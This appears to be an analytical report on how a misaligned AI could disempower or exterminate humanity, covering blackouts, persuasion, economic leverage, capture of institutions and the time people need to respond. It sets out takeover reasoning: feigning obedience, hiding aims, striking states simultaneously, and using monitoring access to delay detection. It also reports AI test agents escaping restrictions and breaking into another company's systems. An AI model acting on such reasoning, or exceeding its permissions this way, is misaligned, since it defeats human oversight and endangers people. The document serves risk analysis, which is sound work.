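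The investigation also gives some idea of how much a selective attacker would have to know. The panel's 49 members had access to the operators' data and still took nearly 11 months and 472 pages to explain the failure. An attacker would need only one method that works, not a full explanation, but would have to understand the relevant part of the system beforehand.

### What accidents can show about attacks

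Both accidents show that a failure can spread far faster than people can react, and that recovery can be quick when the experts are alive, have what they need and face no interference. An attacker could take away some of those advantages. *Talking After Lights Out* (2021), which proposes an emergency network for restarting a grid, predicts that a full restart after a cyberattack would take days or weeks, partly because the attacker may still control the equipment that operators need. In hospitals, the emergency procedures that follow a successful cyberattack last more than 24 days on average, according to *Resilience in the Face of Disruption*. Most hospital services recovered from the CrowdStrike failure within six hours. The comparison isn't fair, because the 24-day average covers only attacks serious enough to trigger emergency procedures, but the gap is very large.

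In other ways, accidents make an attack look easier than it is. Nobody had to find the faults in advance, exploit them at the right moment or hide while doing so. People also learn from failures. CrowdStrike added the missing checks, began releasing such updates in stages and says the same failure can't happen again. An attacker who had used that fault would have needed to find a different one to try again.

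More importantly, neither accident was selective. The update crashed computers in hospitals and airlines alike, and the blackout cut off everyone on the mainland. These cases are good evidence that a small fault can cause wide disruption, but poor evidence that an AI could disable its opponents' command systems while leaving its own suppliers running. They also don't show that people would fail to recover. As Sienicki and Sienicki point out, evidence for one step towards catastrophe doesn't automatically support the whole pathway.

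### Cuba and Ukraine in 2026

Cuba's blackouts of 2026 affected fewer people than the Iberian one but went on far longer. Cuba produces only 40% of the fuel it needs, and its imports dwindled after January, when the United States threatened tariffs on any country that supplied it with oil. In July the national grid collapsed three times in two weeks. One collapse left 9.6 million people without power, according to South China Morning Post's *More hardship in fuel-starved Cuba, hit by third nationwide blackout this year* (2026). After the next, engineers took two days to reconnect the whole system (Torres, 2026, *Cuban National Power Grid Restored After Countrywide Blackout*). *Cuba plunged into 3rd nationwide blackout in 2 weeks* (Rodriguez, 2026) traces the third to a fault in a single generating unit. By September the grid had collapsed at least six times that year, according to CBS News'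 *Cuba's power grid collapses again, leaving millions without electricity*.

A grid short of fuel and spare capacity can fail again after each repair, even if no one attacks it again. So an AI that could cut off a country's supplies might not need to keep striking individual sites, though it would have to maintain the blockade.

Ukraine provides better evidence about deliberate attacks, because Russia is trying to disable its energy system. President Zelensky counted 76 strikes on electricity, oil and gas facilities in one week of October 2026, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Ukraine races to secure energy supplies ahead of winter*. In November almost 700,000 families were without power, and *Russia cuts power to more than 203,000 families around Kyiv* (Mukhina, 2026) reports that repairs were taking four days while the strikes continued. But EconoTimes' *Russian Strikes Will Keep Many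 Ukrainian Power Plants Offline Into Next Summer* describes plants that will be out of action for at least half a year.

Yet Ukraine was still fighting after a large military power had repeatedly attacked one of its essential capacities, and in October it resumed its own strikes on Russia. A nation without reliable electricity is therefore not necessarily disempowered. An AI might do better if it could also disrupt communication and command, or prevent allies from sending equipment, but each of these would require more information and more reach.

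### When disabling kills and killing disables

Even a short blackout can kill people. Officials confirmed eight deaths from the 2025 Iberian blackout. Konstantinoudis and Riou (2026), in *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout*, compared the deaths recorded that week with the number their model predicted without a blackout. They found 167 extra deaths in Spain on the day of the blackout and the next two days, with a plausible range from 28 to 300. They found no clear increase in Portugal, or in Spain over the whole week, perhaps because some of the people who died were so frail that they would have died within days anyway. García-García, León-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage*, had earlier estimated 147 extra deaths in Spain, but their range included zero.

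Other blackouts were worse. Konstantinoudis and Riou cite research that linked the 2003 blackout in the north-eastern United States to a rise of about 25% in non-accidental deaths. In Tokyo, a 2019 outage after a typhoon coincided with 11% more deaths over three days.

Longer shortages cause harm that doesn't appear in a blackout lasting only hours. In June 2026 the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, said that infant mortality in Cuba had doubled to 9.9 deaths per 1,000 births (Briotti, 2026, *Nella Cuba senza elettricità i bambini muoiono*). Survival from childhood cancer had fallen from 85% to 65%, essential medicines were at about 30% of their usual supply, and food production was down by 60%. Türk blamed American sanctions. The figures reflect shortages of fuel and medicine as well as power, so we can't tell from them how many people the blackouts alone killed.

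An attacker may also be unable to predict who will suffer. *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks* describes a French hospital that cancelled surgeries after a cyberattack because staff could no longer confirm which instruments were sterile. An AI that wanted to spare most people would need to anticipate many such dependencies, or restore services before too many people died.

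Indiscriminate killing also disables institutions, which blurs the distinction from the other direction. Suppose a control room depends on ten specialists, each the only person who can do their job, and a disaster kills 30% of the population at random. The chance that all ten survive is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. If three people can do each job, the chance that at least one is left for every job rises to 76%. Losses on that scale could therefore stop a thinly staffed institution even if its buildings and machines were intact. *Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture* (2025) notes that about 378,000 people work in American electricity provision, not counting the construction and manufacturing workers who help maintain the system, and predicts that most of the system would stop working if society collapsed.

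### Would a year without power kill 90% of Americans?

The best-known estimate of deaths from a long blackout comes from debates about electromagnetic pulse (EMP), a burst of energy that a nuclear explosion high above the ground releases and that can damage electronics over a wide area. At a U.S. House of Representatives hearing in July 2008, Congressman Roscoe Bartlett described a novel, *One Second After*, in which 90% of Americans die within a year of an EMP attack, and asked whether this was realistic. William Graham, who chaired the official commission on the threat, replied, "We think that is in the correct range."

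The figure seems to have come from the novel, although Graham gave a reason for accepting it. He thought a basically rural economy could support about 30 million people, a tenth of the population. He also said that nobody had experience of losing the infrastructure of such a large country. Peter Pry, who also worked on the commission, later called it "completely false" that the figure came from the novel. But his evidence, in the Washington Examiner's *EMP threat needs to be taken seriously* (2017), is Graham's reply, and the transcript shows that Graham was answering a question about the novel.

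Others connected with the commission gave different figures. Power Magazine quotes James Woolsey, a former head of the CIA, citing one estimate that two thirds of Americans would die within about a year and another that 90% would. In The National Interest's *Millions of Americans Could Die*, a commissioner named Wood says the commission estimated that a blackout of more than a year would kill tens of millions, "perhaps a great deal more". Tens of millions could be as little as 7% of the population, so these figures don't reflect an agreed estimate.

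We can't work out from short blackouts how many people a year-long one would kill. At the Iberian rate of 167 deaths in ten hours, about 146,000 people would die in a year. That is 0.27% of the peninsula's population, and 90% is more than 300 times higher. But the Iberian rate is surely too low for a long blackout, because people got through those ten hours on food, water, fuel and medicine they already had.

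We can roughly check Graham's reasoning against the population of the United States before it had electricity grids, which was about 50 million in 1880. If the country could support only that many people without power, about 83% of the 300 million living there at the time of the hearing would die. The toll could be higher because modern Americans have fewer working animals and farming skills than their ancestors, or lower because they have better crops and medical knowledge and other countries could send food. The calculation assumes that nobody restores any of the power supply or brings in help for a whole year, and the 90% figure depends on much the same assumption.

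Such a long outage might be possible. Christopher Cox, in an article recommended by Fitzgerald (2026) in *What if America Went Completely Dark?*, warns that a blackout could last years if enough of the grid's ageing, hand-built equipment failed. Critics doubt that an EMP attack would do this. The arms expert Jeffrey Lewis, quoted in Washington Examiner's *New worries about apocalyptic EMP attacks give congressional committee fresh life* (2017), called it "the favorite nightmare scenario" of a small, dedicated group. But that objection is only to the cause of the outage, not to how many people would die if the power did stay off.

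Deaths in the tens of millions seem plausible if the whole country lost power for a year without help. The 90% figure is a worst-case guess rather than a forecast. Even if it were right and applied worldwide, about 820 million people would survive, many of them in places that never relied much on electricity. A long global blackout could therefore be one of the deadliest events in history and still fall far short of extermination.

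| | Disabling chosen capacities | Killing indiscriminately |
|---|---|---|
| Information needed | A great deal: what opponents rely on, what could replace it and whether the attack worked | Little about the victims, but the last survivors may be hard to find |
| Reach | The systems that support serious resistance | Nearly everyone, if the aim is extermination |
| Precision | High, especially if the AI shares power, chips or workers with its opponents | Low, unless the AI needs some people alive |
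| Repeatability | The AI must act again whenever people repair or replace a system, and may need a new weakness each time | Deaths are permanent, but each new attack faces survivors who are harder to reach |
| Unintended deaths | Perhaps hundreds from an outage of hours; perhaps tens of millions in a large country after a year | Deaths are the aim, but they may include people the AI depends on |

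## Judge whether control could be gained without physical force

An AI might gain control without physical force by persuading people, by making itself indispensable to the economy, or by capturing the institutions that command soldiers and police. On all three routes, people would do work that machines would otherwise have to do. The AI wouldn't have to disable an army that already took its orders, or black out a country whose people had agreed to let it run things. Whether it could succeed depends on how much cooperation it needs and what it can do about people who refuse.

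### Persuasion in the laboratory

AI can already out-argue people in writing, according to research from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In three of them, participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a position on a British policy issue. They then chatted for about 14 minutes with an AI or a person who argued for that position, without knowing which, and rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

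| Human persuaders | How far they moved opinion, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of those debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters, four of them world champions, lost to the AI again even after coaching that let them practise against it and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They had also chosen the issues, done paid research beforehand and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

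The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can say. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and the number of checkable claims it made in a conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across the groups, persuaders who made more claims changed people's views more, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. The AI therefore has an advantage only over people who keep reading.

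The fourth experiment tested whether AI could also change what people do. Participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

These effects had faded when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026. Among the 2,782 who answered the policy questions, typically ten months after their conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation. In an earlier experiment with a weaker model, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), between 36% and 42% of the effect remained after one month.

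### Persuasion outside the laboratory

Participants in an experiment have agreed to have the conversation, unlike most people in daily life. To measure how much this matters, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. One group spent eight weeks with a chatbot that covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Another used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had a single openly persuasive conversation.

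Eight weeks of covert argument shifted opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while the single open conversation shifted it by 21. Velez and colleagues conclude that experiments like the Oxford one probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into a debate. Their experiment covered only one policy, and people may raise other subjects more often, but the difference is large enough to take seriously.

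Election campaigns have had the same trouble. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports that only 1.7% of voters replied when one campaign in the 2026 American midterms used chatbots to text them. Even if everyone who replied had moved as far as the Oxford participants did, the average shift among all the voters contacted would have been 0.017 × 12.9, or about 0.2 points. Tadepalli also notes that Republicans accounted for about 90% of the spending on AI-generated advertisements and then did worse than the polls predicted, though this is weaker evidence because many other things affect an election.

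An AI seeking power wouldn't have to win over the general public, though. It might instead talk to a minister who reads its briefings every morning, or an engineer who asks it to explain every alarm. These people have to pay attention to what it tells them, and often can't check it. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. An AI that decides which reports reach a minister can manipulate without arguing, and we can learn little from experiments on chatbot conversations about how well that would work.

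### From agreeing to obeying

Someone who moves an opinion slider from 40 to 53 gives up nothing, but obeying an AI can mean repeatedly acting against one's own interests while other people argue for the opposite. An official who accepts that the AI should run the power grid may change sides a few days later, when a colleague finds out what it has been hiding.

Later arguments can undo an AI's persuasion. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had nearly 4,000 Americans discuss with an AI a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The AI could strengthen or weaken their belief, but subsequent corrections reversed the increase. An AI that depended on false beliefs would therefore have to control what people heard afterwards or keep persuading them indefinitely.

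Persuasion works much better for recruiting helpers than for governing a population. If an AI needs a hundred helpers and approaches a million people, it can succeed even if 99.99% of them refuse, provided that those who refuse don't raise the alarm. The Spanish conquerors also depended on local allies who made up a small part of the population the Spanish came to rule. Governing by persuasion is harder because even a small minority who refuse could be a threat. If 90% of humanity accepted an AI's rule, 820 million people would still reject it, and a few thousand of those in an army or an electricity company might be able to threaten it. The AI would then need a way to stop them that didn't depend on their agreement.

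### Economic leverage without a plot

An AI can also gain power by being useful. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that humanity could permanently lose its influence this way even if AI abilities never jumped suddenly and no AI planned a takeover.

Kulveit and colleagues begin by asking why economies and governments serve people as well as they do. They give at least as much weight to these systems' need for people as to voting, strikes and consumer choice. In the United States, about 60% of national income pays for labour, and consumers do about 70% of the spending, so companies need people both to make things and to buy them. States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, which has given even autocrats a reason to educate their subjects and keep them reasonably content.

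AI could gradually remove the economy's need for people. A company that insists on human approval for every decision loses business to one that lets AI decide in seconds. Investors move their money to the faster company, partly because it can copy an AI overnight, while a human expert takes years to train. Companies and students expect this and stop investing in skills that will soon be worthless, which leaves fewer skilled people and increases the need to replace them with AI. As wages fall, people buy less, and their wishes have less effect on what the economy produces.

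A government that gets most of its revenue from taxes on AI companies also has less reason to care what its citizens think, and the companies can spend some of their growing profits on lobbying against rules that would slow them down. So people can't simply use politics to protect their place in the economy, because economic change is also weakening their political influence.

Nobody has to coordinate this handover of control. A village can lose its only shop even though nobody there wanted it to close, because each household found it cheaper to drive to the supermarket. Similarly, each manager or minister who hands a task to AI may be making a sensible choice, and those who refuse lose out to those who don't.

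Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever but have a shrinking share of economic influence. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs because AI outbids them for land and energy or markets stop supplying necessities.

People can grow richer while losing influence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people own half of the world's capital, and AI-run companies that answer to no human own the other half. Both earn 10% a year on their capital. The companies reinvest all their earnings, while people reinvest enough for their capital to grow 7% a year and spend the rest. After 30 years, people's wealth has grown 7.6-fold, but their share of capital has fallen from 50% to 30%. After a century, it is about 6%.

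Even 6% doesn't make people disempowered in the sense used here if they still vote, staff the army and can take over the companies. The loss has to be lasting, and we can't tell that from economic figures alone.

On this route, the AI doesn't need the hostile skills that seizing power would take, such as keeping a secret, coordinating an attack or defeating a nuclear-armed state. But it does have to do most work better or more cheaply than people, eventually including physical work, and nobody knows whether robots capable of that are ten years away or fifty.

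A misaligned AI might use its position well before it could replace human labour altogether. If a country's payment systems or hospitals ran on it, it could threaten to stop working unless it got its way, as a union can. However, if the AI wasn't self-sufficient, people could threaten to stop running its power stations. The outcome would depend on which side could hold out longer. People could also try to replace the AI with an older model or a competitor's.

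### Would people put up with it?

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues that accounts of gradual disempowerment treat the public as passive and describe feedback that makes the problem worse but not feedback that limits it. People have organised before when technology threatened their livelihoods. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. American screenwriters have already used a strike to demand rules on AI, and Jedlička points out that many of the workers now at risk are skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise.

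Countries would also change at different speeds. The European Union regulates markets and protects workers more than the United States does, and the Chinese Communist Party tightly controls how companies use AI. Jedlička therefore expects varied outcomes, including backlash and violent conflict, rather than a smooth worldwide decline. People might even respond forcefully to the expectation of very advanced AI and change its course before it exists.

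This is a good objection to any forecast that people would gradually lose control without a fight, but it doesn't show that they would win one. The Luddites lost. Jedlička accepts that such revolts often had little lasting effect and that a failed uprising can entrench the order it attacks. A country that chose to keep people in charge would also have to survive competition with countries that didn't. If it survived, it would remain a centre of power with a reason to resist, and humans would not have lost control worldwide.

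The objection also changes what this route requires. Jedlička notes that Kulveit and colleagues say little about conflict and assume that security forces strengthened by AI could hold off a revolution. If so, this route avoids force only until people rebel. People seem least likely to rebel when they are comfortable. A population 7.6 times as rich as its grandparents may not riot over its share of world capital, but one that can't afford food probably will. Relative disempowerment might therefore need hardly any force, while absolute disempowerment might need a great deal.

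### Would loyal AIs protect people's influence?

Another dispute is whether gradual disempowerment could happen even if alignment worked. Suppose everyone had an AI representative that understood their interests and served them faithfully. It could invest their savings, warn them when a new law would reduce their influence, and negotiate with other people's representatives to stop a race nobody wanted. People might then keep their influence even with no useful labour to sell, as a retired factory owner can. If so, gradual disempowerment depends on misalignment.

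Kulveit and colleagues argue that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions would not be enough, partly because competition would still reward whoever gave up the most human oversight. An AI that faithfully represented someone would also be limited by what that person had, and could do much less for someone with neither money nor a vote.

It also matters who supplies the representatives. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that companies could tilt public arguments by deciding which positions their models will argue for. A representative could be loyal on everyday matters and still not argue against the company that made it.

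Much of this disagreement may be about when people get loyal representatives. If people still own property, elect governments and do essential work at that point, their representatives have something to bargain with and could get those rights written into law. If people have already lost all three, the representatives may be able to do little more than describe the problem.

In the example of the two owners, a loyal adviser could point out that taxing away three percentage points of the companies' 10% return would keep people's share of capital at half. But the companies wouldn't want to pay, so people could collect the tax only if they still controlled the tax office, the courts and the police.

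### Capturing an institution

A ruler needs other people to make arrests, guard prisoners and file charges, and any of them can refuse. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners detained President Mikhail Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow. The special forces they were counting on refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days.

If AI did these jobs and obeyed the ruler, that check would disappear. Research on AI-enabled coups has mostly considered human plotters. A president or general could fill an institution with AI systems loyal to them personally. Somebody inside an AI company could give a model a hidden loyalty that would affect every ministry using it. A small group could keep the most capable AI for itself and use it to plan and hack far better than its opponents could.

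Soldiers decide separately whether to obey, but copies of one AI model may all make the same decision. Suppose each of 1,000 soldiers has a 10% chance of refusing to fire on a crowd. About 100 will refuse, which may be enough to make the others hesitate. If 1,000 copies of one model control the weapons instead and all decide alike, there is a 90% chance that none refuses and a 10% chance that all do.

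If an army were automated, its refusal of illegal orders would depend on how developers trained the model instead of on soldiers' decisions. That could make people safer if the developers reliably trained the model to refuse such orders, because the whole army would then refuse. But a few people with access to the training could remove this safeguard, and the crowd facing the army would not know until the order came.

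Officials will probably be easier to replace than soldiers, because much of their work happens on a computer, while replacing infantry would take far better robots than today's. For some years, the more likely danger is a human army whose orders, maps and intelligence all come through AI. Those soldiers could still refuse an order, but they would first have to suspect that something was wrong, and every source they checked might indicate that the order was genuine.

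### When the AI is the usurper

A human plotter needs AI that obeys, while a misaligned AI seizing power for itself must pretend to obey its owners until it no longer has to. The AI has some advantages over the human. If its copies already run a colonel's communications and share its aims, it doesn't have to approach the colonel and risk betrayal. It can also work in many ministries at once, whereas a general usually commands only one army.

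A president who abuses power starts with a legal right to give orders, and officials are used to following them. An AI holds no office, so it would have to issue orders in an official's name or use a cooperative human as a figurehead. An official whose name it used could expose it with one phone call to the right person, unless it also controlled the phones. So it would need to be very good at concealment, even if it needed few weapons of its own.

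Some safeguards work against a human plotter but not against an AI. Training models to obey the law could stop a president from using them in a coup, but a misaligned model might only pretend to be law-abiding. Tests for hidden loyalties help against both, since a concealed aim is dangerous whether someone planted it or it arose by accident in training.

A human coup could also make an AI takeover easier. Plotters who seize a country with AI have to trust it with the police and the army, and they will have removed many of the people who could have monitored it. If the AI handed over power as instructed, that would be some evidence that it was loyal to the plotters, but they would get this evidence only after giving it the chance to keep power for itself.

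An AI that gains control by capturing an institution still relies on physical force. It doesn't need to build its own because people have already organised that force, but it can use it only where the institution can. An AI that had captured one nuclear-armed government would still face eight others, which might have detected the takeover.

### How far each route could go alone

The last column of the table uses Bales's three kinds of disempowerment: domination by an illegitimate power, incapacitation (loss of the means of a decent life), and disenfranchisement (loss of influence over civilisation's major decisions).

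| Route | What the AI must be able to do | Cooperation it needs | Where force still decides | What it could reach alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Get the attention of people who matter and keep them convinced | Continuing belief, above all from officials and armed forces | Against people who aren't convinced and can fight | Disenfranchisement, for as long as people believe it |
| Economic leverage | Do most work better or more cheaply than people | Managers, investors and governments that keep handing work over | When people revolt, seize property or tax the AI's companies | Disenfranchisement, and incapacitation if nobody takes the resources back |
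| Institutional capture | Hold trusted posts while hiding its aims | Officials who give it those posts, and staff who follow its orders | Against army units and states it hasn't captured | Disenfranchisement and domination within the institution's territory |

Disenfranchisement appears in every row because it is the kind of disempowerment that people can bring about themselves, by handing over decisions. The other entries are less certain. Persuasion might count as domination if the AI deceived people into consenting, but the AI would lose that power when they found out. Economic leverage can be used to dominate individuals, as when an employer keeps a worker's passport, but the employer still relies on border guards to enforce passport requirements. People who can't afford food are incapacitated only if someone stops them from taking it.

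None of the three routes could exterminate humanity without further physical means. Persuasion might lead people to lower their guard, or lead some to help kill others, but it can't kill people who have never heard the argument. High prices can starve people who buy their food, but not those who grow or catch it. Kulveit and colleagues think gradual disempowerment could plausibly end in extinction, since an economy that no longer needs people might use up what they live on. In that case, the mines, factories and power plants that crowded people out would be the physical means, and there would have to be enough of them to make everywhere uninhabitable.

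Capturing institutions would bring an AI closest to being able to exterminate humanity, because some institutions own nuclear weapons. But RAND found no plausible way for even the world's combined arsenals to kill everyone. Human soldiers might help an AI keep order if they thought its orders were lawful, but to exterminate humanity they would have to kill their own families and finally themselves. An AI that commanded every government would still need machines, or a weapon that worked without soldiers, to kill the people those governments had never reached.

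## Compare the time available for humans to respond

To stop an AI, people have to notice that something is wrong, identify the cause, decide what to do and then do it. An attempt at extermination or disempowerment succeeds if it becomes irreversible before they finish. Suppose these steps take times n, i, d and a, counted from the moment when people could first notice the attempt. If W is the response window, the attempt succeeds when

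W < n + i + d + a

The table works through one fast attempt and one slow one, using invented times.

| Step | Fast attempt | Slow attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | 1 hour | 6 years |
| Identifying the cause | 24 hours | 2 years |
| Deciding | 12 hours | 3 years |
| Acting | 24 hours | 2 years |
| **Whole response** | **61 hours** | **13 years** |
| Attempt becomes irreversible after | 48 hours | 10 years |

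People respond too late in both cases, by 13 hours in the fast case and by three years in the slow one. In the slow case, if they had noticed the problem after two years instead of six, they would have finished with a year to spare. Earlier detection would hardly help in the fast case, where noticing takes only an hour. Even halving the time needed to identify the cause would leave people an hour too late. But if they could act usefully without knowing the cause, they would need only 37 hours and would finish in time.

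### Acting before the cause is known

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four exercises in which officials, former officials and researchers played the US president's national security team. The story began with a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure that killed 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later in the story, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had caused the attack, had spread around the world and were taking over factories.

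The players favoured very different responses depending on who had attacked. If it was China, they wanted an assertive response that would also deter it from moving elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If it was a rogue AI, they would need China's help to lock down networks quickly. They could hardly do both, so wrongly blaming China might make an enemy of a partner whose help they needed.

Some measures made sense whoever was to blame, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised and protecting critical infrastructure better. But the players doubted that the government could shut down selected systems at short notice, and many thought it might be nearly impossible to respond effectively to an AI that had already spread so far. The week's delay was part of the script, so we can't use it to estimate how long identification would really take.

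### Why extermination has to be almost simultaneous

People who fear for their lives can protect themselves without waiting for a government. A family can lock its door and islanders can turn ships away, even if they don't know who is causing the deaths. In early 2020, Kiribati, Tonga and several other Pacific island countries closed their borders and kept COVID-19 from spreading there for more than a year.

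An AI attempting extermination can let almost nobody escape, so giving people time to respond would greatly reduce its chance of success. If the first deaths gave everyone else a day's warning, and one person in 10,000 used it to isolate successfully, 820,000 people would survive. An AI that attacked one region after another would give the last regions the most warning, and those might well be the hardest to reach.

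Striking everywhere at once matters less if the AI uses a method that isolation can't protect people from, such as overheating the planet, though overheating would give governments years to respond. It also matters less if the AI already controls the world and can stop people from isolating themselves.

### Disempowerment can be slow or sudden

A family that isolates itself may survive, but isolation doesn't protect it from disempowerment. To get their government back, people need organisations that can resist, and organisations have to go through all four steps. An AI that leaves most people alive may therefore have more time to finish what it started.

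An AI seeking to disempower humanity may have even longer if nobody objects. Sienicki and Sienicki note that permanent disempowerment need not begin with an acute disaster, and Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, treats sudden and gradual loss of control as separate risks. If AI gains influence by making people richer, they may notice its influence early, identify the cause correctly and decide to do nothing. The AI could then take decades, but it would have to remain welcome or unnoticed until people could no longer take back control.

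An AI that openly attacks armed states has much less time. Suppose governments need three days to respond to an attack on any one of them, and the AI needs a day to neutralise each of the nine nuclear-armed states. If it attacks them one at a time, it will have neutralised only three when the other six respond. To finish in time, it would have to neutralise at least three at a time. It may have even less than three days, since nuclear states have prepared to respond to missiles that arrive in about half an hour, though they assumed their leaders could tell who was attacking.

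Open disempowerment therefore also requires near-simultaneous action, though against a limited number of institutions instead of everyone alive.

### From the first report of COVID-19 to an emergency

The first weeks of COVID-19 show how long the steps can take when nobody is certain how serious the danger is. Doctors in Wuhan, China, were treating patients with an unexplained pneumonia in December 2019. The table gives the number of days since the city's first public report, which the World Health Organization (WHO) noticed the same day.

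| Date | Day | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2019 | 0 | Wuhan's health authorities report a cluster of cases |
| 9 January 2020 | 9 | China announces that the cause is a new coronavirus |
| 11 January | 11 | Chinese scientists publish its genome |
| 20 January | 20 | China confirms that it spreads between people |
| 23 January | 23 | China locks down Wuhan; WHO's expert committee can't agree on whether this is an international emergency |
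| 30 January | 30 | WHO declares an international emergency |

Scientists quickly identified the virus that causes COVID-19, but China took another 11 days to confirm that it spread from person to person. By the time the WHO declared an emergency, there were nearly 8,000 confirmed cases, and the virus had reached 18 countries outside China. The WHO couldn't force governments to act, and many waited until March to impose strict measures.

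In the fast example above, the attempt would have been irreversible four weeks before WHO's declaration. That comparison is somewhat unfair to the people involved, because most people who caught COVID-19 survived, and a disease that plainly killed nearly everyone would have caused alarm sooner. But it would be risky to assume that governments would respond in two days instead of a month.

### Two models withdrawn in a day

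Governments can act much faster when they know whom to call. On Tuesday, 9 June 2026, Anthropic released its Fable 5 model to the public and Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners. Researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable's safeguards against misuse for hacking. The White House heard about it partly by chance. According to Fortune (2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised it on Thursday during a call scheduled for an unrelated reason.

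Senior officials held an emergency meeting. According to Digital Today, they then took about an hour and a quarter to reach Anthropic's chief executive by phone, and the company refused their request to withdraw the models voluntarily. A formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that users had lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m. Cutting off access took less than five hours from the order's arrival, and the whole response took little more than a day.

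Officials may have saved some of that time by examining the evidence only briefly. Anthropic complained that the order gave no details of the danger. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models could find the same software flaws, and that the Amazon technique exposed no ability unique to the company's new models. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had been overconfident and could have avoided the order by taking the problem seriously. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day, 19 days after the withdrawal. If Anthropic was right about the evidence, the order was a very fast response to a false alarm.

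Five hours is closer to a minimum for the acting step than to an estimate for a rogue AI, because having a cooperative company withdraw its own product is about the easiest way to stop an AI. The government knew who ran the models, and Anthropic obeyed an order it disagreed with. The company could cut off its customers from its own systems, and the models did nothing to prevent it. An AI that resisted might have copies on computers nobody knew about, or people willing to keep it running. Officials would have nobody to send an order to, and would have to find the copies before they could switch them off.

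### When the AI isn't cooperating

In a harder case a month later, AI agents whose hacking skills OpenAI was testing escaped their restrictions and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents were trying to complete the tests, not to seize power.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that an OpenAI team saw agents using the internet without permission about a month before an alert on 27 June. Staff investigated the alert and decided that the test didn't need to stop. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July and that OpenAI received another alert on 19 July. The company connected that alert to the break-in on 20 July and made its role public the next day.

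So about eight weeks passed between the first signs and the discovery of what the agents had done, even though OpenAI was running them itself. The agents had also obtained credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. An AI trying to avoid notice might use such access to lengthen the first step, which would help it more than speeding up its attack by a few hours.

OpenAI staff no longer have to know exactly what is happening before they act on dangerous AI behaviour. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes the new procedure, in which an AI monitor alerts staff, who must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

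This still depends on the monitor detecting the attack. In a test of Anthropic's monitoring, 20 of 40 simulated attacks went undetected in all ten trials, and the monitor reliably caught only eight.

Humans also couldn't stop a powerful AI system by switching off one computer, because such systems run on many. Some members of Congress want to require companies to build in a "kill switch", but the Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) argues that this would cause the disaster it is meant to prevent.

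### Could anyone stop a rogue AI worldwide?

If an AI had already spread around the world, governments might have to consider measures that affected everyone. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three that the United States might be able to carry out alone and at short notice, but none looks reliable.

| Option | Why it might fail | What it could cost people |
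|---|---|---|
| Damaging electronics with nuclear explosions high above the Earth | Buildings shield equipment, nobody can predict the damage, and global coverage could take hundreds of explosions | Loss of power and communications, and perhaps nuclear retaliation by states that mistake it for an attack |
| Shutting down the internet | It has many alternative routes and owners, and the AI might find its own ways to communicate | Disruption to finance, infrastructure and public safety |
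| Releasing specialised AI tools to remove the rogue AI or compete with it for computing power | The tools are speculative and might not work against a sophisticated opponent | Damage to other systems, or a second loss of control |

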